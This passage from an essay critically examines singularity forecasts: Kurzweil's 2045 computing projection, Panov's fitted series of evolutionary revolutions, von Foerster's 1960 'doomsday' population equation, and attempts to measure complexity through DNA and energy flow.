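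The milestones also cannot support the book's claim that the rate of "paradigm shift" doubles every decade. If the rate had always doubled this way, gaps would double with each decade into the past. A gap of fourteen years in the 1970s would imply one of about 14,000 years in the 1870s, but Kurzweil's own chart has a gap of only decades between the telephone and the computer. Kurzweil does say that the rate is doubling every decade "right now", so it may have grown more slowly earlier. In that case the figure describes recent technology, and the evidence for it has to come from the same period.

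### Where 2045 comes from

The date in *The Singularity Is Near* comes from a projection of computing power. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructed the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Here is the argument with the arithmetic filled in.

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second.
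3. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. One year's spending will buy 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second, as much as all human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. One year's spending will buy 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the last step. The calculation uses no key events, so its result doesn't depend on any list of them.

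The figure of a billion is Kurzweil's judgement. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil (2005) writes "I set the date for the singularity" and gives the billionfold figure as his reason. AI Impacts asks why machines that match the whole of humanity in the early 2030s would not already transform society, and suggests that a billion makes more sense as an upper bound. Kurzweil's argument is also based on hardware and assumes that the software will arrive in time.

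The projection also fits a billionfold rise, which takes thirty doublings, into the roughly thirteen years between the third and fourth steps. In the same dialogue, Kurzweil says that the power of information technology doubles about every year, so a billionfold gain takes thirty years. At that pace, the fourth step would come in the early 2060s. The doubling time has to keep shrinking for the step to come by 2045, and Kurzweil expected it to because falling prices attract more investment.

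So far the doubling time has not shrunk. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. This counts against Modis's rule that a trend at the explosive-looking "knee" of its curve has less than a hundredfold growth left, at least if the knee came around 2005, where Kurzweil had put it. (When Modis discussed supercomputers, he allowed the growth to run to 2045 before applying the rule.) But the gain amounts to one doubling about every seventeen months, while yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 500,000.

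### What he says of the dates now

The 2024 book nevertheless says that "we have kept on schedule". It keeps the dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and its introduction relies mainly on a graph of computing power per dollar from 1939 to 2023. It also repeats that rates of change will not become infinite.

The earlier date, 2029, comes from the same kind of data. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in LifeArchitect.ai's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said he had used the price of computing in 1999 to arrive at it. That forecast has held up better than the hardware curve, though AI developed differently from how he described. In 2005 he expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods. In the 2024 book he credits new algorithms and very large collections of data.

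Kurzweil now treats 2029 as a cautious date for human-level AI. In 2024 he told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that it "probably will happen sooner", but that he was "sticking with" 2045. On the Moonshots podcast in 2026, as quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said "I still predict 2029" and expected people not to be convinced in 2026. He still held to both dates in September 2026, according to a Hungarian news report, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

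Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but changed what he predicts for it. In an earlier statement, reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he said people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The 2024 book and the Hungarian report give the increase as a millionfold. He may use such figures loosely, but if they are meant literally, the new target is a thousand times lower and, at one doubling a year, should be reached about ten years earlier than the old one.

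## Panov's series of evolutionary revolutions

Kurzweil's chart cannot give a limit date because its time axis ends at the present. Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, treated the limit date as an unknown and estimated it from the events. His list contains nineteen "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950, and he obtained a date of 2004.

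### The nineteen revolutions

Panov counts human civilization as a late stage of the biosphere, so a single list of revolutions can run from bacteria to the telegraph. He took the biological entries from the literature on fossils and ancient bacteria. For the human entries, he followed the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza, who had both divided all of human history into periods. He also used signs that Nazaretyan had proposed for recognizing such revolutions.

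Panov (2015), in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, describes the common pattern, in which evolution runs into a crisis and the revolution overcomes it. In the second entry, for example, bacteria filled the air with oxygen, which poisoned the organisms that had lived without it, and more complex cells took over.

The last column of the table gives the time left before 2004 at each event, divided by the time left at the next event. In a perfect series, every row would have the same number. Where Panov gives a range of dates, the calculation uses the midpoint.

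| No. | Revolution | Date | Time left ÷ time left at next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.7 |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | 2.6 |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 570 million years ago | 2.4 |
| 3 | Rise of reptiles | 235 million years ago | 3.6 |
| 4 | Rise of mammals | 66 million years ago | 2.8 |
| 5 | Many new kinds of ape | 24 million years ago | 5.3 |
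| 6 | First hominids | 4–5 million years ago | 2.6 |
| 7 | First stone tools | 1.5–2 million years ago | 2.5 |
| 8 | Fire | 700,000 years ago | 1.8 |
| 9 | Standardized stone tools | 400,000 years ago | 3.2 |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture, burials | 100,000–150,000 years ago | 3.1 |
| 11 | Art, advanced hunting gear | 40,000 years ago | 3.8 |
| 12 | Agriculture | 9,000–12,000 years ago | 1.9 |
| 13 | States, writing | 4000–3000 BC | 2.0 |
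| 14 | Empires, new philosophies and religions | 750 BC | 1.8 |
| 15 | Start of the Middle Ages | AD 500 | 3.0 |
| 16 | Printing, manufacture | 1500 | 2.9 |
| 17 | Steam and electricity | 1830 | 3.2 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | – |

The ratios range from 1.8 to 5.3 but show no steady rise or fall over four billion years, which is the regularity Panov wanted to describe.

### The fitted line

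Panov fitted his ideal series, t_n = t* − T/αⁿ, to these dates. The series is a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of the time left until t* against the event number n. The best fit had a shrinkage factor α of 2.67 ± 0.15 and a limit date t* of 2004 ± 15 years. Panov submitted his paper in September 2004 and concluded that humanity was living near the end of a cycle that had lasted four billion years.

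An ordinary least-squares line through the dates in the table, with the limit at 2004, gives an α of 2.73, which is within Panov's margin of error. The line puts agriculture about 19,000 years ago, nearly twice as far back as Panov's date, and the start of the Middle Ages around the year 1050. Every event is within a factor of two of the line. Errors of this size look small on a graph that covers eight powers of ten, but they are not small by historians' standards.

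Panov allows errors of up to 30 per cent in the dates, and these have little effect on α. Moving the origin of life that far changes the fitted α by only about half a per cent. The limit date is much more sensitive. In an exact series, it is determined by α and the last gap. Dividing the 120 years from 1830 to 1950 by (α − 1) gives the time from 1950 to the limit, which falls in 2022. Thirty per cent of the distance from 1950 to 2004 is 16 years. If the information revolution began 16 years earlier, in 1934, the same calculation puts the limit in 1996, and if it began 16 years later, in 1966, the limit is 2047.

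The full fit uses all nineteen events but doesn't determine the date much more precisely. If the limit is set to 2027, the year Korotayev later fitted to an earlier version of this list, the typical distance of an event from the line rises only from a factor of 1.42 to 1.45.

One early date may be wrong by more than Panov allows. Geologists usually place the first great rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, 60 per cent further back than his 1.5 billion. His entry also covers the rise of complex cells, for which 1.5 billion is easier to defend. The choice of date has little effect on α, but it matters when Panov extends the series into the past.

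### What should have followed 1950

In 1950, 54 years remained before the limit. Repeatedly dividing that by 2.67 puts the next revolutions near 1984, 1996, 2001 and 2003. Another would follow about eight months later, and another about three months after that. Infinitely many would occur before 2004, each as important as agriculture or the steam engine.

A generous reader could match the first two dates with the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Nothing as important happened in 2001 and again in 2003, let alone several times within a few months. A limit of 2019, the upper end of Panov's margin, fits only slightly better. It would put the revolutions near 1993, 2009, 2015 and 2018, and that limit has also passed.

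Korotayev notes that the Russian version of Panov's list has a twentieth entry, dated 1991, for the collapse of the Communist bloc and the globalization of information. This is seven years later than the formula predicts, and the event fits oddly in a list that includes the Cambrian explosion. If the next entry is AI, which Modis dates to 2023, then the gap between entries shrank only from 41 years to 32. With an α of 2.67, the second gap should have lasted about 15 years and ended around 2006.

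### Earlier estimates of the acceleration

Panov presented his α as a more precise confirmation of the factor of 3 that the Australian economist Graeme Snooks had proposed in 1996. According to *As Big as it Gets* (Magee, 2006), each major biological or technological transformation took a third as long as the one before, while the total mass of living things grew roughly in proportion. Snooks attributed this to the outputs of one stage becoming the inputs of the next. Panov called this an explanation but not a quantitative theory from which anyone could deduce the numbers. The relationship is now called the "Snooks–Panov algorithm".

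Kapitza had estimated a factor of 2.5 to 3 for human evolution over the past four to five million years. Diakonov had noticed the acceleration since the beginning of agriculture and inferred a "singularity of history" in the near future, without calculating a factor.

The match with Kapitza is weak confirmation, because Panov took his entries for human history from the periods that Kapitza and Diakonov drew up. They had already seen the acceleration in those periods.

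The value of α also depends on how finely a list divides the past. If Panov had kept only every second event, his α would have been 2.67 squared, or about 7.1, with the same limit date. Magee names six of Snooks's revolutions, from the first simple cells to industry. A factor of 3 at each of the five steps between them would shrink a duration 243-fold, but the time left before the present shrinks about twenty-million-fold from the first revolution to the last. Snooks's factor must therefore belong to a finer division of history or to only part of it. Because α depends on the division chosen, its closeness to e (2.718) probably means nothing, and Panov himself found the coincidence merely "funny".

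The Russian computer scientist Sergey Grinchenko used a much coarser division and reached an earlier date. *Exploring the Human History* (Grinchenko, 2024) presents a version in which the ratio between the lengths of successive stages is about 15.15, or e raised to the power e. The ratio comes from research by Zhirmunsky and Kuzmin on critical points in the growth of organisms. Grinchenko's stages begin 28.2 million, 1.86 million, 123,000 and 8,100 years ago, and then in 1446, 1946, 1979 and 1981. The series approaches a limit because the gaps shrink so quickly. The last three are 500, 33 and 2 years, and the next would be less than two months.

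Grinchenko first published the limit date of 1981 in 2001. He interpreted it as the start of a slowdown, whereas others expected a burst of change from the same kind of series. The 2024 scheme also gives each stage a culmination. The stage that began with printing in 1446 took 360 years to culminate in the industrial revolution, while the computer stage of 1946 and the network stage of 1979 took 24 years each. The stage that began in 1981, based on nanotechnology, should again take 360 years and culminate in 2341.

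The idea of calculating such a date is much older than these lists. Korotayev traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 obtained 1921 from one version of his calculation and 2025 from another.

### From 2004 to the middle of the century

In his 2015 article, Panov repeated the estimate of 2004 ± 15 and wrote that "we are now in the time of the Singularity". He called the singularity a mathematical artefact, because no real quantity can become infinite, and described what lies behind it as a "crisis of crises", which he said covers roughly the first half of the twenty-first century.

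Panov reached that longer period by adding other arguments to his fit, including an extrapolation of world population to 2026 and Vinge's forecast of superhuman technology. The fit alone does not support it, since 2050 is 46 years after 2004, three times his stated margin. In a later introduction, written after the Covid-19 pandemic began, Panov and colleagues said that the singular point was no more than a few decades away, or that humanity had already entered a "zone of singularity". The original estimate supports at most the second view.

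Nazaretyan (2017) wrote in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* that Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil had worked independently, with different sources and mathematics, and reached the "unanimous" result of a singularity around the middle of this century. He expected a transition as momentous as the emergence of life. It could end in the decay of the biosphere, a long pause at the present level of complexity, or a civilization that spreads into the cosmos.

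Korotayev points out that, contrary to Nazaretyan's account, the three men did not arrive at the same future date. Panov's date was 2004, which had already passed when Nazaretyan wrote. Snooks calculated no date, and Kurzweil did not fit a curve to the milestones. The only mid-century date among them is Kurzweil's 2045, which comes from the price of computing.

Nazaretyan also thought the revolutions had arrived as if on a schedule, and that this refuted explanations of mass extinctions by meteorites, volcanoes or climate. But Panov's tolerance of 30 per cent is about 20 million years for an event 66 million years ago. An asteroid could have killed the dinosaurs at any time from 86 to 46 million years ago and still fit Panov's line, so the line is no evidence that the asteroid didn't matter.

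### Extending the series before life

Panov made more use of his law for extrapolating into the past than into the future. A period of chemical evolution must have preceded the first cells, but nobody can calculate its length from basic physics or measure it in a laboratory. Panov assumed that this period belonged to the same series as the later revolutions. The first biological phase lasted 2.5 billion years, so the chemical phase before it should have lasted 2.67 times as long, or about 6.7 billion years. Extending the fitted line gives 5.5 billion. He settled on a range of 5 to 7 billion.

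The Earth did not have that much time. Panov cites an estimate that chemical evolution here took less than 0.2 billion years, from about 4.1 to 3.9 billion years ago. This point falls far below the line on his graph and gives the graph the shape of a hockey stick.

Panov concluded that the 6 billion years of chemistry took place on Earth-like planets around stars much older than the Sun, and that life or its ingredients then travelled to Earth through space, a process called panspermia. The chemistry would have started 6 billion years before the first life on Earth, or about 10 billion years ago. That is close to when the disc of the Galaxy formed, with the heavy elements that such planets need.

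Panov went on to argue that the whole Galaxy had developed together. A later version of the argument, *Prebiological Panspermia and the Hypothesis of the Self-Consistent Galaxy Origin of Life*, includes a simulation in which a successful chemical system passes between planets as their stars drift near one another. The system fills 70 per cent of the Galaxy's volume in about 300 million years. Since that is far shorter than 6 billion years, a chemical advance on one planet would reach the others long before they could make one themselves. Life would then begin almost simultaneously on all suitable planets, with the same chemical basis and the same chirality (the left- or right-handedness of its molecules).

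Panov wrote in 2005 that his formula described observations and "can not be used for any serious prediction" of the far future or reconstruction of the very distant past. He thought it was good enough only for suggesting hypotheses. The later version also calls the extrapolation a conjecture.

Even as a conjecture, it raises the question of why the misfit should count against the usual view of life's origin and not against the law. If the law describes only how living things and societies change, it doesn't cover chemistry, and there is no conflict to explain. Panov's argument requires chemistry and life to form one process with one rhythm. He argues that more highly organized systems evolve faster, so chemical evolution should have been slower than bacterial evolution. But the geochemist Erik Galimov, whose theory also treats chemistry and life as a single process, thought the chemical stage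 might have taken only a few million years.

If the law does cover chemistry, it was off by a factor of about thirty the first time Panov applied it outside the data he had fitted. Scientists do sometimes rescue a law by supposing that something is hidden. Astronomers explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet and then found Neptune, but they never found Vulcan, the planet they proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. Panov's Galaxy-wide hypothesis, which also relies on unseen planets, would gain support if life elsewhere turned out to share our chemistry and chirality. If it did not, the hypothesis would fail and the misfit would count against the law again. Until someone finds life elsewhere, the misfit is a reason to doubt that the law reaches back so far.

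The rescue also causes a problem for the first entry on the list. Life appeared on Earth almost as soon as the planet could support it. If life already existed elsewhere, the date of 4 billion years ago marks when the Earth became habitable and is little evidence of the pace of evolution. If life arose across the Galaxy only at that time, it would be quite a coincidence that the Earth became habitable just then.

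The estimate of 6 billion years is also sensitive to the dates used. If the oxygen crisis is dated to 2.4 billion years ago, the first biological phase lasts 1.6 billion years and the chemical phase before it about 4.3 billion, which no longer matches the age of the Galaxy's disc. The law cannot be extended much further back in any case, because on Panov's original figures the phase before the chemical one would have lasted between 15 and 18 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. The later version suggests that chemical evolution may have had many phases.

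## The population equation that pointed to November 2026

A sceptic could argue that the pattern Modis, Kurzweil and Panov found came from the events they picked. A curve of world population is much less open to this objection because every person counts equally. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published such a curve in *Science*, in a paper titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. The curve closely followed two thousand years of population estimates and became infinite late in 2026.

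### The fit and the joke

The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They threw out figures that seemed to have been copied from one another, a check that Kurzweil did not make on his fifteen lists. They then used least squares to find the three unknown numbers in the formula

N = K/(t* − t)^k

The best fit had K = 179 billion, an exponent k of 0.990 ± 0.009 and a limit date t* of 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. An exponent of 1 gives the simple hyperbola. The exponent was a free parameter in the fit, and its fitted value was about one margin of error below 1. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7 per cent.

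That 7 per cent measures agreement with the estimates available in 1960, and those for early dates were educated guesses. For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, while most modern estimates lie between 170 and 300 million. The match improves towards the present. For 1805, when the population reached one billion by modern estimates, the formula gives 850 million.

The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November, but the fit's margin of five and a half years is too wide to identify a day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained the choice of November 13 to Gibbs (2026), in the Newsweek article *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*: "November 13 is von Foerster's birthday. It was a joke." Cohen also pointed to the error bound in the paper's fine print, which runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032.

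### Why growth might follow the square of population

With an exponent of 1, the curve follows the hyperbolic law dN/dt = N²/C. Later writers often round the formula to N = 215,000 million/(2027 − t), which makes C 215,000 million. Doubling the population then quadruples the number of people added each year, from 4.7 million (0.47 per cent) at one billion to 18.6 million (0.93 per cent) at two billion.

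Most populations multiply more slowly as they grow. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, follow a logistic curve as the bottle fills. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they communicate and so can form coalitions. A perfectly coordinated humanity would act like a single player in a game against nature, and extra members would make the coalition stronger.

The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact account in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His argument has three steps.

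1. Each person has the same small chance of hitting on a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once it exists. The level of technology, A, therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people: (dA/dt)/A = gN, where g is a constant.
2. Land is limited, so extra people reduce output per head. Population rises until output per head is back at subsistence. Better technology then supports more people at the same standard of living, and N is proportional to Aᵇ, where b is another constant.
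3. The percentage growth rate of N is therefore b times that of A, which is bgN. Multiplying by N gives dN/dt = bgN², the hyperbolic law.

Kremer compared this with population estimates reaching back a million years and found that, over most of that time, growth sped up roughly in proportion to population. He also found something like a natural experiment in the end of the ice age, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By about 1500, the Old World, which had started with the most people, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, then Australia. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking matches what his theory predicts, but it covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. The Old World, for example, had most of the animals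 suitable for farming.

The population curve had a better foundation than any of the event lists because it described a quantity that someone could in principle count, and its shape had a plausible explanation. The law could fail at the second step of that explanation, which assumes that people turn every gain in technology into more children.

### The formula against the count

The rounded formula gives the population as 215,000 million divided by the number of years left before 2027. For 1960 that is 215,000/67, or 3,209 million. The table compares its results, in billions, with those of the original formula, calculated for the start of each year, and with United Nations estimates.

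| Year | Rounded formula | Original formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 107.5 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades after publication, the original formula underestimated population. The mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the limit date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula started to become less accurate around 1993. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also finds that it worked until the 1990s.

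The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the total did. In the original formula, the yearly rate is 0.99 divided by the years left until November 2026, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. The real rate peaked at about 2.2 per cent in the 1960s, well above the curve, because medicine and sanitation had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high. It fell back to 1.9 per cent by 1975 and to about 1.35 per cent by 2000. The formula therefore broke down in the mid-1970s at the latest. Because fast growth in the 1960s had put the population ahead of the curve, the total took nearly twenty more years to fall behind, and in 1990 it still seemed to fit the formula.

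The doubling times in Hart's *News just in* (2026) show the same break. The population took more than 300 years to grow from half a billion to one billion in 1805, then 121 years to reach two billion and another 48 to reach four billion in 1974. Under a hyperbola, the next doubling should have taken about half as long as the last, but it also took 48 years, with the population reaching eight billion in 2022.

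The cause was a fall in births. Hart reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and that yearly births have dropped from 32 per thousand people to 16. In *Declining Birth Rates and Global Population Change*, the economists Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke estimate that without this decline the 2023 population would have been far larger, with the additional people in poor countries. The second step of Kremer's argument failed because people grew richer as technology improved and chose smaller families, so the gains went into living standards. A fuller version of Kremer's model had allowed for this, with population growth falling once incomes are high enough.

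A direct test of the law doesn't depend on the limit date. For the actual population of 2025, N²/C gives growth of over 300 million people a year, but the world is adding only about 70 million.

### How short the extrapolation looked

The 1960 paper defends its forecast by calculating how closely earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the error was down to about ten years, and the forecast required extending the curve only 4 per cent beyond the last data point.

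The errors shrank largely because the supposed date was getting closer, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Charlemagne's error of 300 years was about a quarter of the time left before 2027, as was Elizabeth's error of 110 years. Napoleon's error and the 1960 error were each about a seventh of the time left. The errors were also measured against a date the authors had calculated from their own fit, not an observed doomsday.

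The 4 per cent is correct in calendar years, but the extrapolation is far longer when measured in doublings. The formula gives fewer than five doublings from the year 1 to 1960, and infinitely many between 1960 and the limit date, each taking about half the time that remains. Shendruk calculates that, under the formula, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Even a close fit to the first five doublings is slim evidence that the curve would hold for the twentieth.

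The formula also fails when extended backwards, giving a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" treats this lightly and explains that its assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past. The conditions that produced the curve could also stop holding in the future.

So the fit did not make 2026 a forecast. The data showed how population had grown while societies used better technology to support more people, but not how long that would continue. The least-squares margin of 5.5 years measured only the uncertainty in the date of the limit, assuming the growth law held until then.

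### Friday the thirteenth

When the day came, there were around 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Many countries now worry about too few births. According to an analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), the world is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps the next generation as large as the last. The population is still growing because there are many young adults and people live longer. Hart gives a projected peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

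*Science* marked the occasion with a short article by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall credits von Foerster's paper with an innovation in modelling and covers both its successful predictions and its failure. Rocha, who studies complex systems and knew von Foerster, thinks the article misses the paper's humour. He argues that von Foerster and his colleagues never believed in the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. He thinks their larger point was that past data are a poor guide to a system that adapts.

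The 1960 text supports some of this. Its subtitle makes the date conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The final section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. According to the paper, this would require halving the birth rate and bringing the average family down to just over two children, both of which have since more or less happened.

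But the paper does not predict that they would. It calls such a control extraordinarily difficult to set up and presents it as something people would have to do deliberately. It also does not read like a warning against induction, since the authors had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations because it had done so for a hundred. They were right about food, and DeGeurin thinks that part of the paper has aged well. Rocha's recollection of talking to von Foerster is closer to the text. Von Foerster told him that the aim was to show how hopeless a stationary model was, and that humanity should act before finite resources forced it to.

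In Gibbs's article, Cohen criticizes von Foerster because he "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, in which growth depends only on the number of people, but unfair to the paper's final section, which is almost entirely about that possibility. Von Foerster and his coauthors understood that people could change course but had no way to put that choice into the formula, so they calculated the date as if nobody would.

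### A limit that moves away

Researchers kept looking for a date after the 1960 law failed. In 2001 Johansen and Sornette, the physicists whose trial limit dates Yakovenko discussed, fitted accelerating curves to world population, economic output and stock-market indices and proposed a common limit around 2052, give or take ten years. Korotayev still takes the 2026 date seriously because it is close to the limits he fitted to the event lists, but he interprets it as a turning point after which change slows down.

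By 2001, population growth had been slowing for over thirty years, and that alone moves a fitted limit date later. In a simple hyperbola, the growth rate is one divided by the time left until the limit, so each year's growth rate implies its own limit date.

| Year | Actual growth rate | Implied limit date |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.2% | 2008 |
| 1975 | 1.9% | 2028 |
| 2000 | 1.35% | 2074 |
| 2025 | 0.85% | 2143 |

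In the early 1960s, population data implied an earlier doomsday than von Foerster's formula had predicted. Since then, the implied date has moved later faster than time has passed, shifting by about seventy years between 2000 and 2025.

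## Curves of measured complexity

Complexity has no agreed unit, so Modis inferred it from the gaps between his milestones. Others have tried to measure it directly by choosing a quantity that should be larger in more complex things and plotting it against the date when each kind of thing first appeared. The three main choices are the amount of functional DNA in a genome, the energy flow per kilogram of a system, and the number of parts, such as neurons or transistors.

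### Working DNA

The total length of a genome is a poor guide to complexity. Humans have 3.2 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, while lungfish have about 133 billion. Much DNA consists of repeats and stretches with no known function. In *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, Sharov (2006) therefore tried to count only functional DNA that does not duplicate other DNA. His five data points all came from living species.

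| Group | Modern stand-in | First appearance (years ago) | Working base pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells without a nucleus | Smallest known genomes | 3.5 billion | 500,000 |
| Cells with a nucleus | A single-celled parasite | About 2 billion | 2.9 million |
| Worms | A roundworm | 1 billion | 73 million |
| Fish | Pufferfish | 500 million | 133 million |
| Mammals | Mouse, rat, human | 125 million | 480 million |

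The points lie close to a straight line on a semi-log plot, with an R² of 0.97. The line rises 7.8-fold per billion years, doubling about every 340 million years. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, give the doubling time as 376 million years and extend the line back to a single base pair, which it reaches 9.7 ± 2.5 billion years ago. The Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, so they conclude, as Panov did from his own series, that life began elsewhere.

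Genomes could be expected to grow exponentially because a large genome has more genes to duplicate and adapt, and a gene that improves copying protects all the others. But the data cover only about ten doublings, and the extrapolation adds nineteen more.

The journal printed its reviewers' objections with the 2006 paper. Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had used, compared the extrapolation to using his own marathon times to predict when he would break the sound barrier. Eugene Koonin pointed out that cells without a nucleus were the only life for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years, yet they supply only one point on the graph. There is no evidence that their largest genomes grew during that time. An early burst of growth followed by a long standstill would also fit the evidence. Sharov replied that if these cells' genomes grew more slowly than those of later life, life must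 be even older. That follows only if genomes also grew slowly before the first known cells, which Koonin disputes. Sharov argues that growth started slowly because the earliest life had only crude machinery for interpreting its genetic information, so most mutations were lethal.

Marzban and colleagues (2014), in *Earth before life*, reanalysed the same five points. Errors in the dates flatten a fitted line and push its starting point too far back. Allowing for a typical error of 500 million years moves the best estimate only from about 9.5 to 8.5 billion years, but the 95 per cent prediction interval then includes 4.5 billion, so the data are compatible with an origin on Earth. This analysis still assumes a constant growth rate, so Koonin's objection also applies to it.

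The result also depends on which species represent each era. For the earliest era, Sharov used the smallest genomes he could find, from parasites that may have lost genes because of how they live. He defends this as the cautious choice because it gives a later date for the origin of life. For recent eras, he followed the "best performing groups" and left out plants, partly because their working genomes had grown more slowly. *Fundamental Complexity Measures of Life* (2012) uses 4 million base pairs of coding DNA for the first bacterium and 600 million for humans. That is a 150-fold rise in four billion years, or one doubling every 550 million years. At that rate, a single base pair would date from 16 billion years ago, before the Big Bang.

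### A new unit for each era

Sharov and Gordon's measure is not useful for the most recent part of evolution, because it shows little difference between fish and mammals and none between mice and humans. They argue that the genome no longer captures complexity once animals store more information in their brains, and humans in language and writing. Sharov and Gordon therefore switch to a new quantity for each new store of information.

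| What doubles | Doubling time | Times faster than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Working DNA | 376 million years | – |
| Brain size in human ancestors and their relatives | 3.2 million years | 120 |
| Number of Chinese characters | 825 years | 3,900 |
| Scientific papers and patents | 15–25 years | 40 |
| Complexity of computers | 18 months | 13 |

Every row describes plain exponential growth, and the acceleration appears only between rows, where the unit changes. Some units are very rough. For example, the third row compares 2,500 characters on ancient oracle bones with 47,000 today, most of which hardly anyone uses.

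Sharov and Gordon would answer that the unit changes because life developed new ways to store information. This is plausible, but joining the rows into one curve would require a way to convert between units, such as how many Chinese characters equal one doubling of the brain, and nobody has one. Sharov and Gordon set computers aside as a single technology, expect the complexity of civilization to keep doubling about every twenty years, and do not forecast a singularity.

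### Energy per kilogram

In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (2015), the Harvard astrophysicist Chaisson measures the complexity of everything by the energy that passes through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. Without the division by mass, a star would count as far more complex than a flower. An adult who weighs 65 kilograms and eats 2,800 kilocalories a day has a value of about 2 watts per kilogram.

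| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.000001–0.001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants and microscopic protists | 0.1–1 |
| Animals, from fish to birds | 0.5–10 |
| Human brain | About 20 |
| Modern society | About 50 |
| Machines, from early engines to jet aircraft | 10–3,000 |

When Chaisson plots such values against when each kind of system appeared, the curve climbs slowly for galaxies and stars, faster for life and fastest for human culture. He thinks the curve is probably the sum of countless S-curves, and he doesn't derive a limit date from it.

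Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020), in *Life's Energy and Information*, argue that the rise within biology comes from a miscalculation. Chaisson's lowest value for life, 0.1 watts per kilogram, is the biosphere's total photosynthesis divided by the mass of all plants. Most of that mass is wood, which uses hardly any energy. For ocean plankton alone, they calculate 10 watts per kilogram, the same as their figure for the human brain. They find that most living things use between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram, with no consistent rise over evolution.

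The figure for society has the opposite problem. Chaisson starts from 19 trillion watts and 7.3 billion people. Getting 50 watts per kilogram from these numbers requires about 52 kilograms per person, so the mass must include only human bodies, not the machines and buildings that use most of the energy. Everything people have built weighs roughly a trillion tonnes, and including it would lower the figure to about 0.02 watts per kilogram, less than that of a plant. There may be good reasons to exclude buildings, but then wood should be excluded too.

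Chaisson's general reply to critics is that exceptions are normal, because evolution works through variation, and that the overall trend matters more than exact values. This is a fair answer to a few odd cases, but if plankton's value matches the brain's, the biological trend no longer starts low. The large difference between stars and living things remains, as does the recent rise in energy use per person.

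The measures also rank the same things differently. Mice and humans rank equally on working DNA, humans rank higher on brain size, and mice rank higher on energy use per kilogram, which is greater in small mammals than in large ones. A jet aircraft ranks far above a human brain on that last measure. In *Increasing biological complexity is positively correlated with the relative genome-wide expansion*, Taft and Mattick prefer the share of a genome that does not code for proteins, which they found to rise with complexity across 85 species. Sharov's count leaves out much of that DNA.

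Authors tend to judge a measure of complexity by whether it gives the order they expect. Chaisson rejects gene counts partly because an apple has about 57,000 genes and a human about 22,300. This is sensible, but it means he already had a ranking in mind. A measure chosen because it agrees with that ranking can't also be independent evidence for it.

### Levels of control and a doubling time of half a year

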